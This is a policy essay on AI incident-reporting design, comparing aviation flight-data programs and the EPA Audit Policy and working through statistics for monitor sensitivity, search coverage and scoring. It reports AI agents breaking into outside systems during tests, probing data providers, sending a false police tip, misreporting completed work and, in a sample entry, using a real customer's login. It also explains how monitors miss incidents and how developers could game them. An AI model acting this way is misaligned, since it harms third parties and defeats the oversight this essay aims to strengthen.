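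This growth is consistent with the idea that protection encourages searching, but doesn't prove it. Airlines also use flight data to control costs, and they may have adopted FOQA as equipment improved. The threat to leave the program is more direct evidence, but airlines that wanted a favorable rule had an obvious reason to make that threat.

The FAA asked airlines without a program why they didn't have one. Of the 76 reasons they gave, 17 were about the airline's small size or limited resources, 14 were about cost, and 14 were about aircraft that were too old or lacked the equipment. None of the reasons was fear of enforcement. The rule had been in force for nine years by then, so it may have removed that fear. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2010 that concern about sanctions and the cost of equipment still deterred some airlines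 from taking full part in voluntary safety programs.

Programs based on employees' reports had spread further. In 2011, 62 of the 94 airlines had an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), which gives employees some protection from punishment when they report safety problems. An airline can collect these reports without fitting recorders to its aircraft, so protection from punishment may be enough to get it to start a reporting program, but not always enough to get it to search for problems itself.

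### Safety benefits and report counts

Airlines credit FOQA with improving training and procedures, and with revealing dangerous trends before they lead to an accident. The FAA's trial found that the programs gave airlines information they couldn't get elsewhere. These are good reasons to expect a safety benefit, but they don't show how many accidents the programs prevented. Simply comparing the accident rates of airlines with and without FOQA wouldn't show this either, because most of the largest airlines had FOQA in 2011, and they differ from small cargo carriers in many other ways.

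NASA has a similar difficulty with ASRS, and calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". The program has received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 safety alerts. NASA says the reports contributed to changes such as the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which restricts nonessential activity during critical parts of a flight. GAO's *Aviation Safety* found that the FAA had not evaluated whether its Compliance Program, a broader move toward cooperation with those it regulates, improved safety. Officials generally believed it did, based on examples.

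NASA warns users not to treat the number of ASRS reports as a measure of how often something happens. It receives several thousand reports a year of aircraft at the wrong altitude, which could be more than half of all such cases or a small fraction of them. One area may also appear to have more near collisions than another only because its pilots know more about the program. The count gives only a minimum, and NASA considers the written accounts more valuable than the totals. Howell and colleagues took the same view of English hospital reports.

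In February 2026, ASRS received 4,695 reports from airline and air taxi pilots, 266 from controllers and 260 from mechanics. The low count for controllers doesn't mean they make very few mistakes, since the three groups differ in size and controllers have their own reporting program.

The same caution applies when a count falls. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) reports that submissions to a program it runs fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. The foundation suggested that safety might have improved, but also that winter weather might have raised the January figure or that members might have become less willing to report.

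FOQA avoids much of this uncertainty because it records flight data automatically, so no one has to decide whether to report. But airlines define events differently. An airline that flags rolls above 40 degrees will record more events than one that flags rolls above 45, even if their pilots fly identically. FOQA rates are therefore best for tracking one airline over time.

### The EPA's Audit Policy

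The EPA makes polluters no promise like the FAA's. If a factory discloses a violation, the agency can use the disclosure against it, but will reduce the penalty under its Audit Policy if the factory meets certain conditions.

An environmental penalty usually has two parts, according to EPA. The gravity-based part depends on how serious the violation was. The other part takes back the economic benefit, meaning the money the company gained by not complying. Under the current version of the policy, which took effect in May 2000, a company that meets nine conditions can avoid the whole gravity-based part (EPA (2000) gives the full text):

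1. The company found the violation through an environmental audit or a compliance management system, an organized set of procedures for checking that it obeys the law.
2. It found the violation voluntarily, not through monitoring that the law already required.
3. It told the EPA in writing within 21 days, or sooner if another law required this.
4. It did so before the EPA or another outsider would probably have found the violation.
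5. It corrected the violation, normally within 60 days, and repaired any environmental harm.
6. It took steps to prevent a recurrence.
7. The violation was not part of a pattern, and the site had not had the same or a closely related one in the past three years.
8. The violation did not cause serious harm, create an imminent danger or break an existing order or agreement.
9. The company cooperated with the EPA.

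If a company fails only the first condition, the EPA can still remove 75% of the gravity-based part, so a company gets a larger reduction for finding a violation through a systematic search than for finding it by luck. Goldberg Segalla's *Changes in EPA Audit Policy Q&A Promotes Voluntary Self-Disclosure* lists two further incentives. The EPA does not recommend criminal prosecution, and it does not routinely ask for audit reports that might trigger an investigation.

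According to EHS Daily Advisor, the 21 days begin when any officer, director, employee or agent of the site has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred, so the company can't delay the deadline by keeping the news from its managers. But as with New York's AI law, the period never begins if nobody at the company learns enough to suspect a violation.

### One penalty, three ways of finding the violation

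Suppose a factory ran for a year without a required filter. It saved $40,000, and the EPA sets the gravity-based part of the penalty at $200,000. The factory caused no serious harm and has a clean record.

| How the violation came to light | Gravity-based part | Economic benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An EPA inspector found it | $200,000 | $40,000 | $240,000 |
| An employee noticed it by chance, and the company met the other eight conditions | $50,000 | $40,000 | $90,000 |
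| An audit found it, and the company met all nine conditions | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 |

If the company missed the 21-day deadline after its audit, it would lose its right to the reduction and could owe the full $240,000.

A company that has found the missing filter could also install one quietly and hope the EPA never learns of the violation. If the EPA has a 20% chance of finding out, staying silent costs $48,000 on average. Disclosure costs $40,000 if the company found the violation through an audit and $90,000 if it found it by chance. In this case, disclosure is cheaper than silence only with the extra reduction for systematic discovery.

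Whether disclosure saves a company money depends on how likely the EPA is to find the violation itself. If the chance is only 10%, silence costs $24,000 on average, and a company concerned only with money wouldn't disclose, whether it found the violation through an audit or by luck. Disclosing saves money only if the chance exceeds about 17% after an audit, or 37.5% after a discovery by luck.

In this example, the policy stops penalties from making an audit a bad idea, but it gives the company only a small reason to pay for one. With a 20% chance of outside discovery, a company that never looks also expects to pay $48,000 if the filter is missing, so an audit that finds the problem saves $8,000. If one factory in four has such a violation, the audit saves an average of $2,000, which may not cover its cost. The company's main reason to audit would have to be the benefit of fixing problems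 early or the chance of finding several violations at once.

### Did companies that reported themselves improve?

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to self-policing later improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators also shifted enforcement away from these companies, and Toffel and Short concluded that the companies had deserved this relief.

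Toffel and Short's findings were more qualified in an earlier version of the research. On average, facilities that committed to policing themselves had fewer abnormal events that caused toxic pollution. But when Toffel and Short divided the facilities by past record, they found strong evidence of improvement only among those with clean records, and not among those with a history of problems, where improvement would matter most.

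The main difficulty with this research is selection bias. Companies choose whether to disclose, and those with conscientious managers are more likely both to disclose and to improve, so the improvement might have happened without the disclosure. Researchers can compare companies that disclose with others that have similar records, but they can't easily tell whether the managers had already decided to do better.

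Surveillance bias may also affect the compliance results. If regulators inspect a company less after it discloses, they will find fewer violations there even if its behavior hasn't changed. The pollution results are less prone to this bias because toxic releases happen whether or not an inspector visits, although someone still has to notice and record them.

Other researchers have found signs that companies disclose strategically. Sarah Stafford's *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (2007) studied US hazardous waste rules and found that facilities that disclosed violations were less likely to be inspected later. Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) compared disclosures under the Audit Policy with violations that the EPA found through its usual enforcement, and found that the typical violation companies discovered through their own audits was relatively minor. A company could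 disclose a few paperwork violations to show good faith, but companies that audit regularly might also have only minor violations left to find.

Self-policing also seems to work better under supervision. In research on hundreds of industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act, Short found that companies that promised to police themselves complied better under certain conditions. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* reports that she concluded regulators achieve more by watching such companies than by warning them. This fits the filter example, in which the reduced penalty has little effect unless the company thinks inspectors might find the violation.

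None of these findings shows how many additional audits the reduced penalties produced, because researchers can see the violations companies disclosed but not the audits that found nothing or those that companies decided not to conduct.

### Why policing can raise a company's fines

*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), by the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen, explains how liability can discourage companies from policing themselves. US law often makes a company liable for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the company tried to prevent them. Policing deters some crimes, but it also makes the authorities more likely to learn of the rest. If the company's total fines rise as a result, it may do better to spend less on policing.

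Suppose a company's employees commit 10 crimes a year when it does no policing, and the authorities detect 10% of them. With policing, the employees commit only 6, but the authorities detect 40%. Policing therefore prevents 4 crimes a year but raises the average number detected from 1 to 2.4. If the fine is $1 million per detected crime, policing adds an average of $1.4 million to the company's annual fines. Doubling the fine doubles that increase to $2.8 million.

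A discount on fines for companies that police themselves can solve this problem, but only if it is large enough. In the example, the fine for such a company would have to fall below about $417,000 per crime, a cut of more than 58%, for policing to lower its total fines. With a cut of 30%, the company would still pay more in fines than if it had never looked.

Arlen considered both reducing penalties, as the Audit Policy does, and restricting the use of what a company's own policing uncovers, as the flight-data rule does. Restrictions on use can be stronger, because the company doesn't have to work out whether a penalty reduction is large enough to make searching worthwhile. But they give the regulator less power over a company that searches conscientiously and keeps finding serious violations.

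### Fines that depend on whether the firm investigated

Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Environmental Self-Auditing* gives a more precise solution. In the earlier example based on their model, the regulator catches 50% of firms that investigated but only 20% of those that didn't, so a uniform fine of 20 discourages firms from investigating.

The regulator can correct this by fining a firm 20 if it investigated and 50 if it didn't. Either way, the firm faces an average fine of 10, which equals the harm. Suppose a repair costs either 6 or 12 with equal probability, and the firm can find out which only by investigating.

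| | Average cost without investigating | Average cost with investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of 20 for every firm | 4 | 8 |
| Fine of 20 or 50, depending on whether the firm investigated | 10 | 8 |

A firm that investigates makes the repair when it costs 6 and accepts the average fine of 10 when the repair would cost 12, so it pays 8 on average. Before counting the cost of the investigation itself, this is 4 more than the firm would pay without looking under a uniform fine, but 2 less under different fines. Society also gains 2 on average, because half the time the firm spends 6 to prevent harm of 10. Under different fines, the firm will therefore investigate whenever the investigation costs less than it is worth to society.

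This solution requires the regulator to know whether the firm investigated, which it often can't tell directly. Pfaff and Sanchirico therefore considered three kinds of indirect evidence: how the regulator learned of the violation, whether the firm disclosed it, and whether the firm took corrective action. The EPA relies on all three to some extent, and its condition about systematic discovery comes close to rewarding investigation directly. But each kind has weaknesses. A firm might do a shallow audit to qualify for the larger reduction. Or it might investigate thoroughly, find nothing, and be unable to show how hard it looked when an inspector later discovers something it missed.

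### Does leniency weaken deterrence?

A company that can avoid most of the penalty by reporting itself may take less care to prevent violations. In the filter example, a company that doesn't audit expects to pay $48,000 for the violation, while one that audits and discloses pays $40,000. This $8,000 difference weakens deterrence, but in return the EPA learns of a violation it would have missed 80% of the time.

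The trade is much worse where inspectors are effective. If outsiders had a 50% chance of discovering a violation, a company that didn't audit would expect to pay $120,000, and the policy would cut this to $40,000 for one that did. The EPA would give up a lot of deterrence to learn about violations it often would have found anyway. Leniency therefore makes most sense for violations that outsiders rarely detect, although discovery must still be likely enough that companies prefer disclosure to silence.

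A regulator could avoid this loss by charging those who report themselves roughly what they would expect to pay if they stayed silent. In the 50% case, the penalty would be just under $120,000. Kaplow and Shavell analyze such schemes in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* and find two advantages. The regulator saves the cost of identifying those who report, and people face a certain penalty instead of risking a larger one. But the approach works best when violators already know what they have done, because a company that must pay for an audit to find out may prefer not to look.

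Regulators can also limit leniency to the punitive part of the penalty and still require companies to repair the damage and compensate victims. The EPA partly follows this principle. According to EPA's *Compliance Incentives*, companies must correct their violations, the agency can still collect the economic benefit they gained, and violations that cause serious harm don't qualify for leniency. A company then can't profit from a violation simply by confessing to it. The Audit Policy also doesn't cancel claims by people the pollution hurt.

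This reply protects deterrence, but it can bring back part of the incentive not to look. Suppose the factory's neighbors suffered $60,000 in losses and would sue only if they learned of the violation. A company that discloses after an audit would pay $100,000. If it stays silent, it has a 20% chance of paying $300,000, or $60,000 on average. Silence is again cheaper, even though the EPA has waived the entire gravity-based penalty. Disclosure would cost less only if the chance of outside discovery exceeded one in three.

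Making victims bear their own losses to encourage audits would be hard to justify. A regulator that wants to preserve victims' claims may have to encourage audits in other ways, such as more inspections or higher penalties for violations the company should have found. Insurance might also help, provided the insurer doesn't raise its premiums whenever a company discloses a problem.

### What is different about AI

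Airlines, polluters and their regulators usually know in advance roughly what counts as an event. Before a flight takes off, the airline can set a limit of 45 degrees, and a factory's permit can state how much of a chemical it may release. People still argue about individual cases, and FOQA teams have to dismiss false alarms.

Some limits on AI agents are just as clear. A developer can list the network addresses an agent may contact, and software can flag contact with any other address. Anthropic's filter for signs of internet access worked similarly, which is partly why the company could search 481 million transcripts. A rule modeled on FOQA could protect such a search fairly easily.

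Much other misbehavior has no such limit. No instrument can show that an agent gave a misleading account of its work or did something its user would have forbidden if asked. AISI had told agents which networks they could attack but not how they could use the open internet, so it had to judge afterward which actions were unsanctioned. Under a policy like the EPA's, a developer and a regulator could disagree about whether an incident had occurred, and therefore about when the 21 days began.

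Aviation's exception for deliberate acts, which denies protection to people who knowingly break the rules, would also need rewording. An AI agent may reason about a rule and then break it without anyone at the developer intending this. If the exception covered the agent's behavior, developers would lose protection when they found some of the misbehavior regulators most want them to look for. A rule for AI would have to apply the exception only to the conduct of the developer and its staff.

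A fixed list of reportable behavior would solve the problem of definition, but it would reward developers mainly for finding kinds of misbehavior someone had already thought of. FOQA partly avoids this weakness because its software can record ordinary measurements from every flight, such as the highest speed on final approach, as well as flag events. Analysts can then spot unusual patterns before anyone has set a limit for them. An AI developer with stored transcripts could also look for unusual behavior and then search its old records for more of it. Its detected count would rise as it learned what to look for, even if its systems behaved no worse than before.

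## How AI reporting rules could credit thorough searching

An AI regulator could protect developers that search their records, much as the FAA protects airlines, but it would need a way to tell a thorough search from a shallow one.

Five measures could help reporting rules credit thorough searching. Developers could publish how much activity they examined and test their monitors with planted incidents. Regulators could require a minimum amount of searching, reduce penalties for incidents that developers find themselves, and keep reports meant for learning separate from enforcement. Researchers, lawmakers and US agencies have proposed or started parts of all five for AI, but a developer could game any of them.

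### Publishing coverage and denominators

For each reporting period, a developer would state how many runs its systems made, how many of those it examined, how it chose which to examine, and how many incidents of each severity it found. Readers could then calculate the share of runs examined and the number of incidents per examined run.

Lemieux and Abouzeid want developers to disclose exposure along with events, and to count the cases they successfully contained as well as the failures. In their reading, neither California's law nor the EU AI Act requires this. Outsiders can estimate part of this information. An appendix to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, for example, compares an index of AI incidents with an index of AI use. The comparison can suggest whether known incidents are growing faster than use, but not how hard anyone looked for them.

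*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends that reporting rules cover training, evaluation and internal use, and that they specify which data developers must keep. Both recommendations affect the total number of runs used to calculate what share a developer has examined. A developer that counted only its customers' runs would leave out the break-ins of 2026, which happened in tests. If a developer deleted most of its transcripts, it could claim to have examined 100% of those that remained. A rule should therefore measure coverage against the runs a developer made, whether or not it kept the records.

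A developer could also define a run in a way that lowers its incident rate. The runs behind Anthropic's four break-ins each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. If a developer split every 30-hour run into 30 one-hour runs, its incident rate per run would fall to a thirtieth. Adding millions of harmless runs to the total would also lower the rate, as the rates calculated from Anthropic's scans showed. To limit both tricks, a rule could require developers to report hours as well as runs, with separate figures for each kind of activity, such as hacking tests with internet access or customers' coding work.

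The number of incidents is also debatable. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* says four developers disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorized actions by their agents between July and October 2026. The security company executive who wrote the article counts more than 80.

US agencies have begun to standardize the terms "control incident" and "near-miss". In October 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten voluntary practices for managing incidents in AI training and testing. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures.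 A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one.

The attack on Hugging Face would count as a control incident, although California officials said it didn't meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI. But the word "significant" leaves developers to decide how many smaller events to include.

### Testing monitors with planted incidents

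A developer can estimate the sensitivity of its review by hiding known cases of misbehavior among the transcripts. If it plants 100 cases and the review catches 80, the sensitivity to cases like those is about 0.8.

The test should count a planted case as caught only if it reaches the final incident record. A monitor that flagged every transcript would never miss a case, but staff couldn't read everything it flagged. Staff may also dismiss correct warnings, as Anthropic's reviewers did with some about the company's training environments.

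According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the federal practices similarly advise developers to red-team their monitors and have independent auditors assess how they detect incidents. They also suggest placing canaries, which are decoys that reveal when an agent has exceeded its limits. Canaries help catch real incidents, unlike planted cases, which measure how many real incidents the developer is likely to miss.

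Anthropic ran a small version of this test on its safeguards, using incidents it already knew about. The classifiers that block dangerous actions in products such as its coding tool would have stopped two of the three main break-ins. That suggests a sensitivity of 0.67, but with only three cases the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.14 to 0.98. Larger tests narrow the range. A monitor that catches 18 of 20 planted cases could still have a true sensitivity as low as 0.72, while one that catches 180 of 200 is unlikely to be below about 0.86.

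A developer could get a high score by planting obvious cases, training its monitor on the planted cases or warning its reviewers about them. It could also plant mostly the kinds of misbehavior its monitor catches best. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of unauthorized logins but only 15% of false claims that work was completed. The developer would measure a sensitivity of 0.55 if it planted equal numbers of both, and 0.95 if it planted only unauthorized logins.

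An outside tester could prevent much of this by writing the cases, keeping them secret, replacing them often and publishing the results for each type of misbehavior. But the tester could still plant only misbehavior that somebody has thought of.

### Scoring by the highest rate the evidence allows

With coverage and sensitivity known, a regulator could judge developers by how high their incident rate might still be. Statisticians call this an upper confidence limit. The one-sided 95% limit is the rate at which a search would turn up so few incidents only 5% of the time. For rare events it is approximately:

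**upper limit = U ÷ (runs examined × sensitivity)**

U is 3.0 if the search found no incidents, 4.7 if it found one, 6.3 if two, 7.8 if three and 10.5 if five. The first value is 3.0 because a search that should find three incidents on average has about a 5% chance of finding none. Medical researchers use the same "rule of three" when no cases of a side effect appear in a drug trial.

Take two new imaginary developers.

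| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs examined | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Sensitivity | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Runs examined × sensitivity | 500 | 90,000 |
| Incidents found | 0 | 5 |
| U | 3.0 | 10.5 |
| Upper limit on the incident rate | 0.6% | 0.012% |

A has the lower incident count, but B's score is about 50 times better. A's system may behave better than B's, but A hasn't searched enough to show it. To match B's score without finding any incidents, A would have to examine about 51,000 runs. If A raised its monitors' sensitivity to 0.9, it would need only about 28,500, so better monitors also improve a developer's score.

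A's score can improve even if it finds more incidents. If A examined 10,000 runs at its current sensitivity and found three incidents, its upper limit would fall from 0.6% to about 0.16%.

The comparison assumes that the runs are comparable. If only 1% of B's runs gave its system a real chance to misbehave, B has examined only 1,000 relevant runs, and its limit for those is about 1.2%, twice A's. The comparison also assumes that each developer picked its runs without regard to whether they were likely to contain incidents.

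The incidents must be independent. If a single fault caused all five of B's incidents, they amount to one event. Treating such batches as the unit of counting raises B's limit to about 0.026%. AISI's tests showed how incidents can be linked when some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

The planted cases must also be as hard to notice as real ones. If B's reviewers catch 90% of planted cases but only 9% of real incidents, B's true limit is 0.12%.

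A developer could game the score by ending its search while the results look good. Suppose A's true incident rate is 0.5% and it finds nothing in 500 runs, which would happen about 8% of the time. Another 500 runs would on average turn up two or three incidents and worsen its score from 0.6% to 0.63% or 0.78%. If A suspected this, it would rather not continue. A regulator can remove this incentive by fixing the number of runs before the search starts and counting every search the developer begins.

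### Estimating what two searches both missed

Another way to estimate undetected incidents is to search the same activity twice and compare the results. If the searches are independent:

**estimated total = first finds × second finds ÷ overlap**

Suppose the first search finds 12 incidents and the second finds 10, including 6 that the first also found. The second search caught half of the first search's incidents, so it probably catches about half of all incidents. That would make the total about 20. Together the two searches found 16 different incidents, so both missed about 4. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations by catching, marking and recatching animals.

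Anthropic's first scan found three incidents. Its search of 481 million transcripts found four, including those three. The formula gives 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4, which suggests that Anthropic has found every incident.

This result isn't reassuring, because the searches weren't independent. Anthropic knew about all four incidents before it began the larger search, and both searches used AI to look for signs that a model had reached the internet. If there had been 20 incidents and 16 had left no sign that either search could recognize, both searches would still have found the same few, and the formula would still have given 4.

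The estimate will instead be too high if the second team deliberately looks where the first did not, because the overlap will be small. With no overlap, the formula gives no estimate. A developer that wanted a low estimate would give the second team the same monitor or tell it what the first had found.

Searches are more likely to be independent if they use different evidence. Transluce, the laboratory that found OpenAI's agents probing data providers, used public records that OpenAI didn't control. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that Transluce's data moved the earliest known activity of this kind back from May 2026 to March 2026, and possibly to November 2025. A TechRadar article recommends that companies keep their own logs of what agents do in their systems, so that they don't have to rely on the agents' own accounts.

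Aviation already combines many sources of this kind. Wei and Heim cite a study that estimated the FAA's database captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most of the reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed.

Even separate sources can miss the same incidents. An AI's break-in at another company may leave traces in both the developer's records and that company's, but an AI's false claim to have finished a task may leave traces only in the developer's transcripts. A regulator should therefore usually treat the estimated total as a minimum.

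### Setting a minimum search

A developer whose customers don't read incident reports might accept a poor score and search very little. A required minimum search would prevent this. The regulator could set the minimum with the upper-limit formula, by picking a rate it wants to be able to rule out and requiring developers to examine at least 3 ÷ (rate × sensitivity) runs. To rule out a rate of 0.1%, a developer with a sensitivity of 0.5 would have to examine 6,000 runs without finding an incident. With a sensitivity of 0.9, it would need about 3,300.

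Random samples are poor at catching rare break-ins, so the rule could also require developers to review every run in which an agent had access to outside systems. It should set a deadline for that review. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and the company didn't detect it until late September, 72 days later according to TechRadar. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the police criticized the delay. Under current state laws, a reporting deadline wouldn't have started to run during those 72 days, but a one-week deadline for reviewing such runs would have passed in July.

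A bill Anthropic has drafted for Congress would require a form of minimum search. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, developers would have to test their most advanced models, and independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess the models and the companies. The evaluators would have to report an imminent risk of catastrophe within 72 hours of completing an assessment. A competing House bill, the FRONTIER Act, also includes independent audits and incident reporting, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

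Arnold and Llerena favor regular reports on models that developers use internally. They say that evaluators such as METR have argued for periodic reporting because companies have an incentive to rush assessments just before a release.

Under a minimum rule, a developer might do only the required amount. It might also choose its safest runs to examine, or have an outside vendor run the dangerous tests and leave those runs out of its total. The auditor should draw the sample from a list that includes vendors' runs.

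Developers might also prefer lenient evaluators. Anthropic's bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. But an evaluator that hopes for another contract still has a reason to avoid reporting bad news. A regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning evaluators to developers.

### Smaller penalties for self-found incidents

In the first section's example, the penalty for a self-found incident, F, was 10, and searching was worthwhile only if F fell below 5. A regulator could try to halve F by waiving fines, as the EPA does for some polluters.

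But the regulator controls only part of F. If fines account for 6 of the 10 and lost customers for the other 4, waiving the fines is just enough to make searching worthwhile. If lost customers account for 6, the developer still loses more than it gains by searching, even with no fines.

GovAI recommends piloting safe harbors, rules that shield those who meet certain conditions, to encourage candid early reports. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) also propose a safe harbor in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, but theirs covers liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system. So a developer could be protected from a claim over what it reported and still be liable for the incident itself.

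*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also suggests that developers pay a sum in advance and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith. This could do more to counter the incentive not to look. A regulator could adapt it by returning the money when a developer completes an agreed search, whatever the search finds.

Suppose a search has a 20% chance of finding an incident, and each discovery leaves the developer worse off by 5. The expected penalty for searching is then 1, on top of the cost of staff and computing time. A refund of 2 would make the search worthwhile if staff and computing time cost less than 1. The developer would get the refund even if it found nothing, so it would have no reason to invent incidents.

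Regulators can also help outsiders find what a developer misses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* supports safe harbors for outside evaluators, which would let them look for faults with less fear of being sued.

A developer could abuse a discount by keeping quiet about an incident until a journalist asked about it, then claiming to have found it first. To prevent this, the regulator should require a dated record of the discovery and a report within a fixed period. A developer could also run a token search to earn the discount, so the regulator should require the minimum search and a reasonable score on planted cases. These conditions would not stop a developer from reporting minor incidents and hiding a serious one.

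### Keeping learning apart from enforcement

A report meant to help other developers avoid a mistake should be as candid as possible. But Hoefer notes that an account of what failed and what engineers knew would also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. They suggest governments may need a separate system for each.

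*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends requiring developers to disclose severe incidents and letting them report others voluntarily to an anonymized database at NIST, modeled on NASA's reporting system for pilots.

Some voluntary channels already exist. The federal practices ask developers to share control incidents and near-misses with centers at NIST and the NSA. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed to share certain vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, although the Future of Life Institute found it unclear how they use the agreement. To encourage sharing, Kolt and colleagues would give developers access to others' information only if they supply their own.

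NASA's system is hard to copy in the AI industry, partly because only a few companies develop the most advanced models. NASA receives reports from many thousands of pilots, so removing the name from a report usually hides who wrote it. But a report of an AI agent breaking into a company that hosts models would point to OpenAI even with every name removed. The database could delay its publications or combine several incidents, but both would make the lessons less useful.

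The other difficulty is that NIST is less independent than NASA. NASA is separate from the FAA, but NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which, under Anthropic's bill, could ask a judge to halt a dangerous model. Developers might doubt that NIST would keep their reports from the officials preparing such a case, so the law would have to forbid NIST from sharing them.

Hoefer reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers in October to disclose incidents immediately and put a defense official in charge of designing the process. Fast reports help officials limit harm, but developers usually don't know the causes when they file them. A reporting system meant for learning could give developers time for a fuller analysis.

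Protection should not cover concealment or recklessness by the developer's staff. A developer would lose it if staff destroyed transcripts or lied about an incident, or if managers knew that a test was connected to the internet and let it continue. The model's own conduct should not affect whether the developer is protected.

A broad exception for recklessness could also discourage searching. If failing to act on any warning counted as recklessness, managers might tell engineers not to write warnings down. The rule should therefore require proof that someone understood a serious danger and chose to ignore it.

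Developers could also use confidential reports to hide incidents that the public should know about. To prevent this, the duty to disclose severe incidents would have to apply even when a developer has filed a confidential report. As with flight data, officials could still use evidence from other sources, and courts could still obtain the original transcripts.

### Trivial reports and wasted effort

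A rule that gave credit for each reported incident would encourage developers to send in trivial ones. A thousand reports of agents closing the wrong program could also hide a report of a break-in. Under upper-limit scoring, however, each serious incident worsens the score, so a developer might record a break-in as a near-miss.

Regulators could reduce both problems by scoring each level of severity separately and giving no credit for the number of reports. An outside auditor could also rate a random sample of cases without seeing the developer's ratings. The auditor and developer would still disagree on some cases, but regulators could see if a developer consistently rated its incidents as milder than the auditor did.

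Developers can also inflate measures of effort. Suppose a developer's monitor misses half of all incidents. Adding a second monitor that also misses half, independently of the first, would raise the combined detection rate to 75%. Running the first monitor again would double the computing and might leave the rate at 50%. A rule that credited hours, spending or transcripts read would treat the two choices alike. The regulator can distinguish them using planted cases, so it should count each transcript once and credit a second pass only if it catches planted cases that the first pass missed.

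Further searching may also stop being worthwhile, because some AI misbehavior is harmless, like some of the blood clots that hospitals find by scanning. Once the upper limit for severe incidents is low enough, the developer may do more good by fixing known faults than by looking for new ones.

### Leniency when the developer could have prevented the harm

If a developer carelessly left a test connected to the internet and its agent broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital would have reason to object to a reduced penalty for the developer, because the damage is the same whether the developer or the hospital discovers it.

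The regulator can apply the discount only to fines, so that victims keep their right to compensation. But the developer then has less reason to search when victims are unlikely to discover what happened, as with the factory's neighbors. Requiring a minimum search helps because the developer must look even if it expects to pay for what it finds.

Leniency is also easier to defend for a new fault than for a repeated one. GovAI recommends that developers plan fixes for failures and that someone check whether the fixes are made. A rule could withhold the discount if an incident had the same cause as an earlier one and the developer hadn't completed the promised repair. But this would give developers a reason to describe old faults as new, so an outsider should review the cause of any serious incident.

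### Small developers and open models

Auditors, planted cases and stored transcripts cost money, and a small company has fewer runs to spread the cost over. Anthropic's bill builds on its policy framework, which would cover only developers that build very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

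Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that this kind of focus leaves out important risks. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available AI models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. They also note that developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026. A small company can build a risky agent from someone else's model, so a rule could base a company's duties on what its agent can do, such as spend money or control a computer, as well as on the company's size.

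Upper-limit scoring is also unfair to small developers if regulators look only at rates. Suppose a small company makes 2,000 runs a year, examines all of them with a perfect monitor and finds nothing. Its upper limit is 0.15%, more than ten times B's. At that rate, it would have only about 3 incidents in its next 2,000 runs. If B made 100 million runs a year, it would have about 12,000 incidents at its upper limit of 0.012%. A regulator should therefore multiply each developer's upper limit by its number of runs before deciding who needs closer attention.

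Small developers could share monitors and planted cases, perhaps supplied by the company whose model they use. This would reduce the cost, but developers sharing a monitor would all miss the same kinds of misbehavior.

### A sample report entry

A usable entry must describe the incident and the search that found it. It should also answer questions like those Arnold and Llerena raised about the Hugging Face attack, such as how long detection took. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a NIST workshop whose participants recommended common formats for incident reports and better preservation of evidence. Preservation matters because an AI system may respond differently the next time, so investigators may be unable to reproduce the incident.

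In this imaginary entry, the developer found two incidents of the same severity in 60,000 runs, with a sensitivity of 0.8. The upper limit on the incident rate is 6.3 ÷ (60,000 × 0.8), or about 0.013%. The public would see the figures needed to judge the search. Details that could expose a victim or a security weakness would go to the regulator or the learning system instead.

| Field | Sample entry | Who sees it |
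|---|---|---|
| What happened | An agent testing a booking tool used a real customer's login after its test login failed | Public |
| Severity | Moderate: it entered an outside system and did no lasting damage | Public |
| Setting | Internal test of an unreleased model, with internet access and without customer safeguards | Public |
| Dates (2027) | Occurred March 3; detected March 9; hotel company notified March 10; regulator notified March 11 | Public |
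| How found | Scheduled review by the developer, with no earlier tip from outside | Public |
| Total activity | 240,000 test runs with internet access from January to March, lasting 400,000 hours | Public |
| Coverage | 60,000 runs (25%), which an outside auditor chose at random before the search | Public |
| Sensitivity | The review caught 80 of 100 planted cases of unauthorized access, which the auditor wrote | Public |
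| Incidents of this severity | 2, with separate causes | Public |
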